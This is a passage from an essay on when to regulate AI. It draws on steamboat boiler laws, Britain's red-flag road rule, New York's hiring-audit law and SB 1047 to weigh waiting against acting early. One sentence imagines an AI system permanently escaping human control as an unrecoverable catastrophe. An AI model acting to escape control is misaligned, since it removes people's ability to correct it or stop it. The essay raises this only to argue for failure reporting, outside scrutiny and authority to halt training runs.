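It took Congress 33 years to get from a vague law to a good system, and each law corrected a fault that the previous one had revealed. A detailed law in 1807, when Robert Fulton's first successful steamboat sailed, would probably have specified the wrong things. Britain made that kind of mistake with road vehicles. In 1865 Parliament limited them to four miles an hour in the country and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but a version of the rule applied to the first petrol cars until 1896.

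Early experience with AI audits also gives some support to the case for waiting. New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law gave employers wide discretion to decide that it did not apply to their software, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

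SB 1047 would have required frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The governor vetoed it, and California's replacement law of 2025 left out that requirement. After the incidents of 2026, six large companies promised to bring in outside auditors within months. This suggests that experience can persuade people where warnings have failed, although the companies may also have hoped to avoid a stricter law. Their accord is still more like the steamboat law of 1838 than the 1871 one, because it does not specify what an auditor must test.

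The steamboat record is a weaker argument for waiting than it first looks. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, studied boiler explosions with federal money and reported its findings in 1836, two years before Congress passed its vague law. Congress therefore had better information than it used, and its delay in acting on that information probably caused some of the deaths between 1838 and 1852.

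Waiting to make rules also works only if people survive the first mistakes. When a boiler exploded, it killed people on one boat, and everyone else could find the cause and change the law. An AI system that permanently escaped human control, or a pathogen designed with AI's help, might leave no such opportunity. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI will recur until a catastrophe forces people to reconsider, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

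Suppose that waiting a year would produce a rule worth $1 billion more but would risk a disaster that costs $10 trillion. Waiting would do more expected harm than good if the chance of that disaster is higher than one in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the chance for AI anywhere near that precisely, since even reactor experts in 1957 gave guesses that differed by a factor of 10,000.

Critics can fairly object that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, because someone can always imagine a larger disaster. Early rules can also do permanent damage, for example by giving one government or a few companies lasting control over AI. The possibility of a disaster with no second attempt is therefore a poor reason to write detailed technical standards before anyone knows what works, but a much better reason to make sure now that companies report failures quickly, outsiders can examine their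 systems, and somebody has the authority and practical means to stop a dangerous training run.
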